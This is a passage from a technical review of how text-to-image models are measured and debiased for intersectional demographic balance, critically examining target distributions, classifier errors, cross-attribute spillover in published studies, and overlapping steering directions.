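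### Most statistics are marginal

Setting a target for the joint distribution of 24 groups takes 23 independent numbers for every prompt, while setting targets for the three marginal distributions takes only six. With 144 groups, the joint target takes 143 numbers and the marginal targets take nine.

Published tables are rarely this detailed. The labour statistics that Luo and colleagues cite classify workers by occupation and age. Fu and colleagues cite a table from the same US agency that covers occupation, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, but not age. Even combined, the two sources can't give the share of older Black women among accountants. Survey records on individual workers might, but in small occupations some groups would contain only a handful of respondents. Jung and colleagues note that such joint distributions are rarely known.

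Separate figures for gender and race don't determine the share of each combined group. If an occupation is 30% female and 20% Black, Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of it. Multiplying the two figures gives 6%, but this assumes that gender and race are independent within the occupation. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau have worked out when good results on separate attributes guarantee good results on their combinations. Their bounds concern fairness measurements in general and can't recover the missing figures for an occupation.

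People often assume that attributes are independent without discussing it. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) includes a test in which a language model writes image prompts to match several distributions at once. The instructions give separate US Census shares for gender and race, and a single normal distribution for height with a mean of 169 cm, and tell the model to sample each attribute independently. A model that followed them perfectly would describe men and women who were equally tall on average. This is harmless in a test of random sampling, but it would be the wrong target for realistic pictures, and checking each attribute's distribution separately would not reveal the error.

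Jung and colleagues make up for the lack of joint figures by sampling from FairFace, the balanced face collection that serves as their reference. Every sampled face comes with all its attributes, so the sample has a joint distribution without anyone having to specify it. However, this distribution does not depend on the occupation in the prompt. A collection of photographs of real accountants would reflect the occupation, but also the biases of whoever took and selected the photographs.

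### A change of target can reverse a result

Shukla and colleagues tried a target distribution based on photographs. They collected 48 pictures of computer programmers from Google Images and labelled them with the same automatic question-answering model they used on generated images. They then recalculated how correcting one attribute affects that attribute and others. Their score is the distance from the target before the correction minus the distance after it, so a positive score means the correction helped.

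The most striking change was in clothing in images from Kandinsky 2.2. Diversifying clothing had an effect of +0.88 on clothing itself when the target was equal shares of formal and informal clothes, but −0.79 when the same images were compared with the photographs instead.

We would get exactly these values if 45 of the 48 generated programmers and 44 of the 48 photographed ones were dressed informally. On a scale where an all-informal set is at a distance of 1 from an even split, the generated set starts 0.88 away from the even split, and enforcing that split reduces the distance to zero. The generated set nearly matches the photographs at first, with a distance of 0.04, but enforcing the even split increases that distance to 0.83.

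Forty-eight search results are a weak basis for a target, since a search engine doesn't choose pictures to be representative. That weakness doesn't affect the arithmetic, which applies equally to gender and race. If an occupation is 90% male and a model draws 93% men, a shift to 50% is a large improvement when the target is equal shares, but a large error when the target comes from labour statistics. A claim that a method reduces bias, or that correcting one attribute harms another, therefore means little unless the target is known.

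### Prompts whose facts decide who appears

For some prompts, history or an institution's rules determine who should be in the picture. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after widespread complaints about historically inaccurate pictures. Jung and colleagues cite the example of racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives another example, in which instructions to diversify the output lead a model to misrepresent the Founding Fathers of the United States. The paper introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark that prompts models to depict participants in real historical events and compares the people in the images with the historical record.

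Fu and colleagues ran a small test with prompts such as "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Most of the methods they compared produced mainly images of men, but one that adds group words such as "female" to the prompts in equal numbers produced somewhat more women. Their own method, which edits the prompt's vectors, produced mostly men, and they conclude that it preserves the intent of the prompt.

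The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because an unmodified model would pass the same test, and so would any method that corrects too little. On ordinary occupations, the method also shifted gender less than the added words did, with an $F$ of 0.56 against 0.73. It applies the same calculation to every prompt without checking whether a change would contradict a fact. The evidence would be stronger if the method matched the added words on "engineer" and the unmodified model on "the Pope". The test also covered only gender, and it mixed roles that exclude women by rule, such as the papacy, with roles that could be overwhelmingly but not entirely male, such as a medieval trade.

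Jung and colleagues propose making the target depend on the prompt. Their example is "an image of a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", for which a measure shouldn't penalise a model for drawing no women. They replace the reference distribution $R$ with $R_q$, which is specific to each prompt $q$. This is an easy change to the formula, but it is hard to know what $R_q$ should be for a prompt that nobody has considered in advance.

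Choosing a target distribution is harder with several attributes, because a prompt may settle some and leave others open. "The King of France" settles gender and, in practice, race, but not age, since some kings came to the throne as children. A player at the 2022 World Cup was a man and probably under 40, but his race depends on the team. A system therefore has to decide separately for each attribute whether to debias, because a single switch that turns debiasing off for historical prompts would lose the variation that the facts allow.

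Separate targets for each attribute aren't enough if the facts connect the attributes. Changing "a nurse" to "a retired nurse" sets the age range, and if fewer men entered nursing decades ago, it should also change the gender split. Small changes in wording can also change who fits the prompt. Without a year, "a German soldier" could be a woman or a Black man serving today.

A possible compromise is to use equal shares unless there is good evidence for another distribution, which is close to Nizam and Davis's fallback. How well this works depends on how reliably the language model detects that it lacks evidence. If the model wrongly reports low confidence about a historical event, the fallback would diversify a picture whose demographics should have followed the historical facts.

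### Which categories to count

What counts as equal shares depends on the list of categories. Shen and colleagues merged their race labels, eight by their count (though they name seven), into four classes. Equal shares across the four classes give Black people 25% of the images and the combined class of White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people another 25%. Equal shares across the seven named labels would give Black people 14% and the people in that combined class 43%.

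With two genders, merging classes reduces 14 groups to eight, which are easier to label and have more images each. But merging can hide imbalance within the merged classes. If the target for a merged class is the sum of the targets it replaces, merging can make a set of images look closer to its target but never further from it.

Luo and colleagues also use four race categories, but theirs are White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. They keep the last two separate because combining them would hide differences between them. They leave out Hispanic and Latino people, arguing that this is an ethnicity whose members vary so much in appearance that a classifier could only recognise them by stereotypes. This is a fair point about classifiers, but the omission means the score can't show whether a model ever draws Latinos.

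Nizam and Davis measure skin tone instead of reading race from faces. Their software crops the face, computes an angle from its colour values and assigns one of six types on the dermatological Fitzpatrick scale. They argue that skin tone is visible in an image, while race is a social category that appearance doesn't reliably reveal. Luo and colleagues object that skin tone is superficial and that racial distinctions also rest on other features. Both criticisms are right. A skin-tone scale can put a dark-skinned Indian woman and a Black woman in the same class, so it wouldn't detect that either group was missing. Measuring skin tone also creates a mismatch in Nizam and Davis's system, because its targets from labour statistics use race labels. They accept that matching such a target doesn't guarantee any particular distribution of skin tones, and they calculate the error only when the target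 is in skin tones.

Nearly all of this work treats gender as binary. Shen and colleagues cite the difficulty of depicting non-binary identities and the lack of public datasets, and Luo and colleagues say that no one can reliably infer such an identity from an image. Adding a third gender value would also increase the number of groups from 24 to 36. These are good reasons not to trust a classifier's count of non-binary people, but the omission isn't harmless, because a set of images without any non-binary people can still get a perfect score.

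Age is continuous, so any boundary is arbitrary, and studies choose different ones. Shen and colleagues classify a 35-year-old as young, while Luo and colleagues and Fu and colleagues classify the same person as middle-aged. Luo and colleagues classify a 58-year-old as middle-aged, but Fu and colleagues use elderly. Results on "age balance" from these studies are therefore not comparable. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) names arbitrary boundaries as a limitation of counting combinations, along with the treatment of multiracial people, who belong partly to several categories. It suggests allowing for partial membership and continuous attributes, which would avoid arbitrary boundaries but require labels that current classifiers don't provide.

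The labels they do provide are much better for some attributes than for others. The accuracy figures for CLIP and for the fine-tuned classifier of Luo and colleagues come from a comparison of six models, and the other four were uneven too. The last column again assumes that errors on the three attributes are independent:

| Model | Sex | Race | Age | All three (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% | 24% |
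| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% | 52% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% | 28% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% | 49% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 61% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, none of the five models is the most accurate on every attribute. MiniCPM-V-2 is the most accurate on race but the least accurate on age, where it does about as well as random guessing among three age bands. A researcher who chooses a classifier for its performance on gender or race may find it almost useless once age is added.

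Such errors can make a model look more balanced than it is. If every image in a set shows a young person, a classifier that is right 82% of the time and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two age bands will report 9% of the people as middle-aged and 9% as elderly. With 24 groups, a classifier that gets all three attributes right for 61% of images would put about 19 of 48 images in the wrong group, including some in groups that are really empty. Shukla and colleagues tested how such errors affect their own scores by deliberately changing labels. Changing 5% of the labels shifted the estimated effects by 10%, and changing 10% shifted them by 17.3%.

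## Evidence that correcting one attribute shifts another

A method meant to change only the gender split of generated doctors may also change their races or ages. A *spillover* is a change in one attribute caused by an intervention on another. It can be harmful, for instance if the added women are all young, or helpful, for instance if asking for different races also produces more women. Researchers measure spillover by debiasing a model on one attribute and scoring the others again, or by adding attribute words to a prompt and counting how often each group appears.

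### Fine-tuning for gender, for race and for both

Shen and colleagues made an early measurement. They fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one to balance gender, one to balance race and one to balance the eight combinations. They tested each version on 50 occupations that the training had left out, and ran four older methods for comparison:

- *debiasVL* removes the directions linked to an attribute from the prompt's text vectors.
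- *Unified Concept Editing* (UCE) rewrites some of the model's attention weights.
- *Concept Algebra* removes attribute directions from the network's predictions during sampling.
- *Ethical Intervention* adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender".

The table gives the pairwise score, where 0 is perfect balance and the worst possible values are 1 for gender, 0.5 for race and 0.25 for the combinations.

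| Attribute corrected | Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unmodified model | 0.67 ± 0.29 | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |
| Gender | debiasVL | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.02 |
| Gender | UCE | 0.59 ± 0.33 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |
| Gender | Ethical Intervention | 0.56 ± 0.32 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| Gender | Concept Algebra | 0.47 ± 0.31 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.02 |
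| Gender | Fine-tuning | 0.23 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |
| Race | debiasVL | 0.84 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| Race | UCE | 0.62 ± 0.33 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Race | Ethical Intervention | 0.58 ± 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |
| Race | Fine-tuning | 0.74 ± 0.27 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.14 ± 0.03 |
| Both | debiasVL | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Both | UCE | 0.72 ± 0.28 | 0.36 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |
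| Both | Ethical Intervention | 0.55 ± 0.31 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| Both | Fine-tuning | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

Fine-tuning for race alone cut the race score from 0.42 to 0.12, but the gender score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. With two genders, the score is the gap between their shares, so the more common gender's average share of the images rose from about 84% to 87%. Fine-tuning for gender alone raised the race score from 0.42 to 0.44.

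Whether these small rises are real depends on the ± values, which Shen and colleagues do not define. They cannot be standard errors of the mean. A standard error of 0.29 over 50 occupations would require a standard deviation of about 2, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. They must describe the spread across occupations, and the individual scores fit this: the unmodified model scored 0 on gender for "cardiologist" and 0.95 for "farm equipment service technician". If the two sets of 50 scores were independent, the standard error of the difference in gender scores would be

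$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29^2 + 0.27^2}{50}} \approx 0.056.$$

The rise of 0.07 is 1.2 times that, so it is not clearly beyond chance. A paired test, which compares each occupation with itself, would be more sensitive. The rise would be significant at the 5% level if the scores before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above about 0.6, but the table does not give the scores for each occupation, which the test needs. Even a significant result would describe only one fine-tuned model, and another training run might shift gender by a different amount.

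Fine-tuning for both attributes gave scores of 0.16 on gender and 0.09 on race, better than either single correction achieved on its own attribute. Improving one therefore did not require worsening the other, although the same training reduced the share of old people, which it did not control. Training on both attributes may not have caused the better scores, because the training differed in other ways. The gender model learned from a classifier trained on photographs of celebrities, while the joint model used one trained on the more varied FairFace collection. The joint model also trained for 14,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for gender and 12,000 for race.

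The gender correction shrank the gender gap by two-thirds but hardly changed the combined score, which went from 0.21 to 0.20. Nearly everyone still belonged to the same broad race class, so splitting that class between men and women filled two of the eight groups and left the other six almost empty.

### What the other methods did

Among corrections that improved their target attribute at all, debiasVL caused the clearest harmful spillover. When aimed at race, it improved the race score slightly, to 0.38, but widened the gender gap to 0.84, a rise of about 3.5 standard errors by the same rough calculation.

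However, debiasVL was unreliable even on the attribute it was meant to correct. When applied to gender, it raised the gender score to 0.98, close to the worst possible. Shen and colleagues found that its effect depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With the shorter prompt "A photo of a {occupation}.", it widened the gender gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.61 to 0.92 when trained on its original list of occupations, but narrowed it to 0.38 when trained on Shen and colleagues' list. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how gender and race interact in the model.

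Ethical Intervention produced a helpful spillover. The sentence about gender lowered the race score from 0.42 to 0.37, also about 3.5 standard errors, and the sentence about race lowered it by the same amount. The two sentences gave gender scores of 0.56 and 0.58. Which attribute the sentence names seems to matter little; any appeal to fairness may lead the model to draw a slightly wider range of people. The gains are small, though, and a sentence about both attributes still left a gender gap of 0.55.

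UCE's gender score fell to 0.62 when it targeted race and rose to 0.72 when it targeted both attributes. With a spread of around 0.3 across occupations, neither change can be distinguished from chance. The comparison with Shen and colleagues' own models is also uneven, because they trained UCE on 37 occupations and their models on 1,000.

### A shift that an average can hide

The pairwise score does not account for the direction of a shift. Suppose a correction for race raises the share of men by 10 percentage points in every occupation. An occupation that was 80% male becomes 90% male, so its gender gap grows from 0.6 to 0.8, while one that was 20% male becomes 30% male, so its gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4. The average gap stays at 0.6 even though the gender mix has changed in both. The average spillover can therefore be small even when individual prompts shift a lot.

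Luo and colleagues found one such shift in SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates images in very few steps. For the prompt "tennis player", 50.94% of the people were women. Adding a race changed this to:

| Race added to the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| None | 50.94% |
| White | 56.28% |
| Black | 40.00% |
| East Asian | 35.31% |
| South Asian | 21.88% |

Luo and colleagues single out the South Asian result and describe the other races as balanced, but 35% women is not balanced either. They don't report how many images the table is based on. All but one of the percentages correspond to a whole number of images out of 320. If there were 320 images per prompt, the difference between two rows would have a standard error of about four points, so the falls for Black and East Asian players would be too large to attribute to chance, but the rise for White players would not.

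Labelling errors are an unlikely explanation, since the classifier matched human annotators on sex in all 1,000 validation images. But the result comes from one prompt on one model. Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that interventions "often" have such effects, and a single example cannot establish how often they occur.

The figures show that a simple correction for race could upset the gender balance. A system that added the four races to the prompt in equal shares would produce 38.4% women, the average of the last four rows. It would achieve racial balance but lose an almost perfect gender balance. South Asian women would make up 5.5% of the images and South Asian men 19.5%, compared with 12.5% for each of the eight groups if the shares were equal.

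### Eight attributes corrected one at a time

Shukla and colleagues tested many more pairs of attributes, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26 occupations. They corrected gender, age, ethnicity, body type, clothing, emotion, disability and surroundings one at a time with ITI-GEN, a method that learns extra prompt tokens from example pictures. After each correction, they measured whether the other attributes had moved closer to equal shares. In 29.4% of cases, the correction moved another attribute further from equal shares.

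This is the most widely applicable figure in the literature covered here, but it is easy to overinterpret because it includes any worsening, however slight. If a correction had no effect on another attribute, the new images would still differ from the old ones by chance, and the attribute would look worse about as often as better. That alone would give a rate just under 50%, or lower if some attributes did not vary. For example, nearly every picture might show someone without a visible disability both before and after, and such a pair would count as unchanged.

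ITI-GEN probably did real harm in some of these cases, but the count cannot separate real harm from noise, so 29.4% is not a reliable rate of harm. A better count would include only changes larger than those normally found between two fresh samples from the same model.

The figure also covers more than demographic attributes. Eight attributes make 56 ordered pairs in which correcting one could affect the other, and only six of these involve gender, ethnicity and age alone. The rest include effects such as fewer outdoor scenes after a change in body type. Shukla and colleagues do not report a separate rate for the six demographic pairs, or say how many of the remaining 70.6% improved rather than stayed the same.

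### How BiasConnect estimates spillover

Running a correction for every attribute and occupation is expensive. Shukla and colleagues therefore built BiasConnect, a tool that tries to predict spillover from changes to the prompt. To estimate how correcting ethnicity would affect gender among athletes, it works as follows:

1. It generates 48 images from the neutral prompt, then 48 from each *counterfactual prompt*, which names one value of the attribute to be corrected. For ethnicity there are six, such as "a photo of a south asian athlete".
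2. A visual question answering model labels every image. For gender, the question is "What is the gender (male, female) of the person?"
3. The tool pools the images from the six counterfactual prompts in equal shares. This simulates a perfect correction of ethnicity.
4. It measures how far the gender split is from the target in the neutral images ($w_{\text{before}}$) and in the pooled images ($w_{\text{after}}$).

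The result is the *Intersectional Sensitivity*, the same score that changed sign for programmers' clothing when the target changed:

$$IS = w_{\text{before}} - w_{\text{after}}$$

The value is positive when the correction helps and negative when it does harm. Covering eight attributes and 26 occupations takes 33,696 images and 269,568 labels per model.

The distance $w$ is a Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the share moved times the distance it moves. That makes sense for age bands, which have an order, but there is no natural distance between "happy" and "tired". The published numbers suggest that the tool ignores order and uses the share of images that would have to switch values, divided by the maximum possible share. *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues,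 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported unscaled values for two examples that the later paper gives in scaled form, and both conversions fit this distance. When the target shares are equal, the distance is 1 minus the score $F$ of Chen and colleagues, and with two genders it is the same as the pairwise score. The rise from 0.67 to 0.74 after Shen and colleagues' race correction therefore corresponds to an average $IS$ of −0.07.

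The tennis player images illustrate the calculation, with four races instead of six. The neutral prompt produced 50.94% women, which is 0.0094 from an even split. The largest possible deviation is 0.5, so $w_{\text{before}}$ is 0.0094/0.5, or about 0.02. The pooled images have 38.4% women, so $w_{\text{after}}$ is 0.116/0.5, or about 0.23. $IS$ is therefore about −0.21.

### Athletes, librarians and other examples

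For athletes, Shukla and colleagues found an $IS$ of −0.40 from ethnicity to gender. They attribute it to South Asian athletes, whom the model mostly drew as men. This cannot be the whole explanation, because South Asian athletes make up only a sixth of the pooled images. If the neutral prompt gave 50% women, the South Asian prompt gave none and the other five prompts stayed at 50%, the pooled images would have 42% women and $IS$ would be −0.17. The rest of the effect must come from the other five prompts, or from chance.

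This result could plausibly be due to chance. With 48 neutral images and 288 pooled ones, an $IS$ for gender has a standard error of roughly 0.15. A value of −0.40 is well outside that range, but Shukla and colleagues chose this example from several thousand combinations of model, occupation and attributes, and a few of those would look extreme anyway.

The librarians from Stable Diffusion 3.5, who looked serious in formal clothes and happy in informal ones, are an example of helpful spillover. Varying their clothes also varied their expressions, with an $IS$ of +0.31. *Bias Connect* concludes that varying the clothes is sufficient and that emotion needs no correction of its own. That depends on the target. The tool recognises four emotions: happy, sad, serious and tired. If all librarians were serious at first and half became happy, $w$ would fall from 1 to 0.67, for an $IS$ of +0.33. This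 is close to the published value, yet nobody in these pictures would look sad or tired. (Few users would ask for more tired librarians, which is an argument against equal shares of emotions rather than against the tool.)

In other examples, diversifying one attribute made another more skewed or more varied. Increasing gender variety among musicians skewed their ages in FLUX.1-dev. For salespeople, naming different ethnicities varied the clothes more than asking for different clothes did. This counts as an improvement under $IS$ and is useful to someone who wants varied clothing, but it could also mean that the model dresses some ethnicities in stereotyped ways.

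One comparison suggests that harmful spillover in generated images need not reflect a pattern in real photographs, although its sample of photographs is weak. Shukla and colleagues collected 48 internet photographs each of computer programmers, male programmers and female programmers. Balancing gender increased the variety of body types in the photographs but reduced it in images from Stable Diffusion.

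### What Intersectional Sensitivity leaves out

$IS$ compares only marginal distributions. If "musician" produces equal numbers of young and old people, "female musician" produces only young women, and "male musician" produces only old men, $IS$ from gender to age is zero even though age depends entirely on gender.

The first version of BiasConnect would have caught this with a chi-square test. It checked whether the distribution of age differed between the male and female prompts, and kept a link between two attributes only if the p-value was at most 0.0001. Seven occupations listed in *Bias Connect* had 5 to 14 such links each. The later paper uses $IS$ alone and does not describe this test.

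The chi-square test has the opposite weakness, because it compares the counterfactual prompts with each other and not with the neutral prompt. If "male musician" and "female musician" gave the same mix of ages, but a younger mix than "musician", balancing gender would make the musicians younger, yet the test would find no link between gender and age. A study of joint balance therefore needs both measures.

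### How well the predictions match real corrections

Shukla and colleagues tested BiasConnect by comparing its predictions with the changes they measured after applying ITI-GEN to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average correlation was 0.65, though some occupations had higher correlations, such as musicians at 0.91. In the first version of the study, the average was 0.696, and correlations ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses. The figure for nurses is not very informative because they had only five links.

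Some of the correlation is built into the calculation. The prediction and the measured change each subtract a different $w_{\text{after}}$ from the same $w_{\text{before}}$, so a high $w_{\text{before}}$ raises both. If all three distances were unrelated and equally variable, the expected correlation would be 0.5. Real distances are certainly related, so 0.5 is not the right baseline here, but it shows why 0.65 is weaker support than it appears. Correlating the two values of $w_{\text{after}}$ while controlling for $w_{\text{before}}$ would be a fairer test.

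BiasConnect's predictions were also tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against a correction that adds attribute words to the prompt, and the correlation rose to 0.95. This test is partly circular, because BiasConnect makes its predictions from very similar prompts. It mostly measures whether two samples from those prompts give similar results. The high correlation still suggests that random variation does not swamp the differences between pairs of attributes. It does not show that BiasConnect can predict the side effects of fine-tuning or guidance, and the table from Shen and colleagues gives reason for doubt. Four methods aimed at race in the same model gave gender scores from 0.58 to 0.84, so there may be no single spillover from race to gender to predict.

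The estimates also depend on the number of images. According to *Bias Connect*, leaving out 40 of the 48 images changed the estimates by 79%, so the tool may be unreliable with the eight or 12 images per prompt that some other studies generate.

The true labelling error rate could be higher than 5%, a rate that was enough to shift the estimates by 10%. The question answering model had an error rate of 18% in earlier work. Shukla and colleagues expect a lower rate because their questions are multiple choice. They report near-perfect labels for gender, surroundings and emotion, but give no measured error rate for age or ethnicity.

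Their test also changed labels at random, whereas real errors may follow a pattern. If the labelling model tended to judge women as younger than men of the same age, adding women to a set of images would make the set look younger even if the true ages stayed the same, and this would look like a spillover from gender to age. Changing labels at random cannot reveal this bias, but having people label the ages of a sample of the men and women could.

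### Newer models and the effect of rewording

The fine-tuning results and the 29.4% figure both come from early versions of Stable Diffusion. BiasConnect is the main source of evidence on later models. Its estimates differ between models, so a spillover found in one does not reliably predict a spillover in another. For example, age was the attribute least affected by changes to others in Kandinsky 2.2, while changes to body type had the least effect on other attributes in Playground 2.5.

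*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion without debiasing them. The latest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was less gender-biased on average than its predecessors. Over the same generations, the share of people who looked White rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0%. The developers changed the data, text encoders and network design between versions, so there is no evidence linking this rise to the improvement in gender bias, even though the pattern resembles a spillover.

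The study is more useful for judging experiments that add words to a prompt. It phrased each occupation in five ways and generated 20 images for each phrasing. The standard deviation of the share of men across phrasings was 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.0 for SDXL and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Much of this is sampling error, since the share in sets of 20 images from an evenly split model would vary by about 11 points even with identical wording. The increase from model to model may be due to better balance, because shares near 50% vary more by chance than shares near 0% or 100%.

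Adding "Black" or "South Asian" to a neutral prompt changes its wording as well as the race it specifies. An experiment could control for this by adding a word unrelated to race, such as "local", and measuring how much the gender split changes. Without that control, the 11-point fall in the share of women among Black tennis players could partly reflect the rewording. The 29-point fall among South Asian players is much harder to explain that way.

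## Why attributes interfere inside the model

A spillover that remains after controlling for wording can still come from the training data, from how the model represents attributes, or from the attribute classifier. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes steering a generator of celebrity faces towards two attribute values at once. The images matched both values 89.7% of the time on average over eight combinations, but only 68.4% of the time for blond men. Any of the three sources could explain the lower figure, and they are hard to separate.

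Only 1% of the training images showed blond men, so the model may have learned too little about them. Of the blond people, 97% were women, so a steering direction (a vector added to the model's internal state) for "blond" may also push towards "female". The classifier that scored the images could also have mistaken some blond men for women. Any mixture of these causes could explain the score. An earlier steering method scored only 46.7% on blond men, which suggests that scarce data do not explain all of that method's shortfall.

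### Correlated and scarce training data

A model trained on captioned photographs learns which attribute values occur together. If most South Asian tennis players in the data are men, then "South Asian" makes a male player more likely, even if the network stores race and gender separately. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation for their tennis result, citing a probable lack of South Asian women athletes in the data, but they did not count how many there were. If the data held few South Asian players but as many women as men among them, the model might draw them poorly, but the scarcity alone would not lead it to draw mostly men.

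Girrbach and colleagues have the gender and race labels needed for such a count, but their published test does not cover the link between the two, and they did not label age. They do list "aging" among the topics most typical of White men, a pattern that could teach a model to associate old age with that group. They also note that associations can pass through a third word, so a direct count would miss part of the effect.

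An easy way to test whether a model has learned a combination of attributes is to name the whole combination in the prompt. If "a South Asian woman playing tennis" reliably produces one, the model has learned the combination but assigns it a low probability. *Debias Anything* (2026) cites measurements in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only women for "nurse" under four different wordings. A method that reweights what the model already draws for those prompts has no male nurses to reweight, although the prompt "a male nurse" might still produce one.

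It is more serious when a model fails to draw a combination that the prompt names. Luo and colleagues found that models could not correctly draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could draw the reverse pairing. Both prompts contain a husband, a wife, an East Asian person and a White person, so the models can draw each element but fail to combine them correctly in the first prompt. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the correlation in its data, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model.

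### Errors in the attribute classifier

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a classifier with high average accuracy can still mismeasure shares if it is more accurate on one class than another. On a set with equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that recognises 99% of the men and 81% of the women is right 90% of the time but reports 41% women. A classifier with those two rates reversed is also right 90% of the time but reports 59% women.

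A false spillover appears when the classifier's accuracy differs between groups. Suppose it labels every man correctly but recognises 95% of White women and only 75% of Black women. In an all-White set that is half women, the measured share of women is 47.5%. If a correction makes half of the people Black, the measured share falls to 42.5%, although the true share is still 50%.

When a classifier guides training, its errors can also change the images the model generates. A gender classifier trained on those celebrity photographs could treat blond hair as a sign of a woman, and a model trained on its scores could start generating more blondes. People labeling the images would catch a spillover that existed only in the classifier's scores, but they would confirm this one because the images do contain more blondes. Detecting the classifier's role would require a second training run with a different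 classifier.

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses labels from two human annotators, who inspected 600 images from the original model and 600 from the debiased one. Correcting ethnicity among firefighters cut the share who looked young from 68.5% to 26.5%, with no change in gender. Correcting gender among nurses raised the share who looked elderly from almost none to 33.5%.

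These percentages are consistent with a sample of 200 images per occupation. At that sample size, the fall among firefighters is about nine standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. Annotators labeled the images without an automatic classifier. The paper attributes the side effects to entanglement in the model's latent space, but correlated training data would also fit these numbers, and the annotators' labels are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

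### Overlapping directions

Many debiasing methods add vectors to the network's internal state. Let $u$ be the steering direction for "male" and $v$ the one for "old", both of length 1. Their cosine, $u \cdot v$, is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. In a simple model, the shift in an attribute is the dot product of the added vector with that attribute's direction.

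Suppose the cosine is 0.3. Adding both directions at strength 1 shifts gender by

$$(u+v)\cdot u = 1 + 0.3 = 1.3,$$

and it shifts age by 1.3 as well. To get the intended shift of 1 on each, both strengths should be $1/1.3$, or about 0.77. With five attributes whose directions all have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, each attribute receives its own push plus 0.3 from each of the other four. The shift is then $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and the correct strength falls to about 0.45.

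The error also differs between groups. Adding $u+v$ to generate an old man shifts each attribute by 1.3, but adding $u-v$ to generate a young man shifts each by only 0.7 in the intended direction. A method that uses one fixed strength could therefore target every group equally often and still generate some groups less reliably than others.

For any number of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, put all their cosines in a matrix $C$ with entries $C_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$. Strengths $s$ produce shifts $Cs$, so the strengths for the wanted shifts $w$ are

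$$s = C^{-1}w.$$

If the "male" and "old" directions have a cosine of 0.3, shifting gender by 1 without changing age requires a strength of 1.10 for "male" and −0.33 for "old". The negative push cancels the change in age that the "male" push causes.

The correction becomes unstable when the directions are nearly parallel. At an estimated cosine of 0.95, the same request needs strengths of 10.26 and −9.74, which almost cancel. If the true cosine is 0.93, age shifts by −0.21 instead of staying the same. At an estimated cosine of 0.3, overestimating by the same 0.02 shifts age by only −0.02.

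Directions can be redundant even when no two of them are close. Suppose a developer computes one direction per race by subtracting the average over all races from each race's average. These directions add up to zero, so the matrix $C$ has no inverse. Dropping one direction solves this. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $C$ is a more general fix, which keeps the strengths moderate but leaves some spillover.

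### Where the overlap comes from

Some overlap comes from the examples used to compute a direction. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) computes directions from pairs of prompts written by a language model. When the pairs for age also differed in gender, such as a young woman and an old man, the resulting age direction changed gender too.

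A modest skew can produce the cosine in the worked example. Suppose the model represents age and gender by perpendicular vectors $a$ and $g$ of length 1, where $g$ leads from "woman" to "man". If 80% of the old examples but only 50% of the young ones are men, the old average minus the young average is $a + 0.3g$, which has a cosine of 0.29 with $g$. Balanced pairs would remove this overlap, but not any overlap within the model's own representation.

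*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) looked for such overlap in CLIP's image embeddings, which have 512 numbers each. For each attribute, the study selected the 100 positions that best predicted it and counted those that two attributes shared:

| Attributes | Shared positions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 31 | 19.5 |
| Gender and race | 37 | 19.5 |
| Age and race | 20 | 19.5 |

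Age and race share no more positions than two random selections would, though the paper calls the overlap "severe entanglement". Vectors can also use the same positions without pointing in similar directions. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two positions but are perpendicular. The counts are a good reason not to debias by overwriting individual positions, but they are weak evidence about cosines inside a diffusion model.

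A better test would recompute the directions from balanced examples, correct the strengths with $C$, and have people label the results. If the spillover disappears, overlapping directions were probably the cause. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so if correcting race shifts gender but a comparable correction of gender does not shift race, overlap in this simple model cannot be the whole explanation.

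### What removing a direction takes with it

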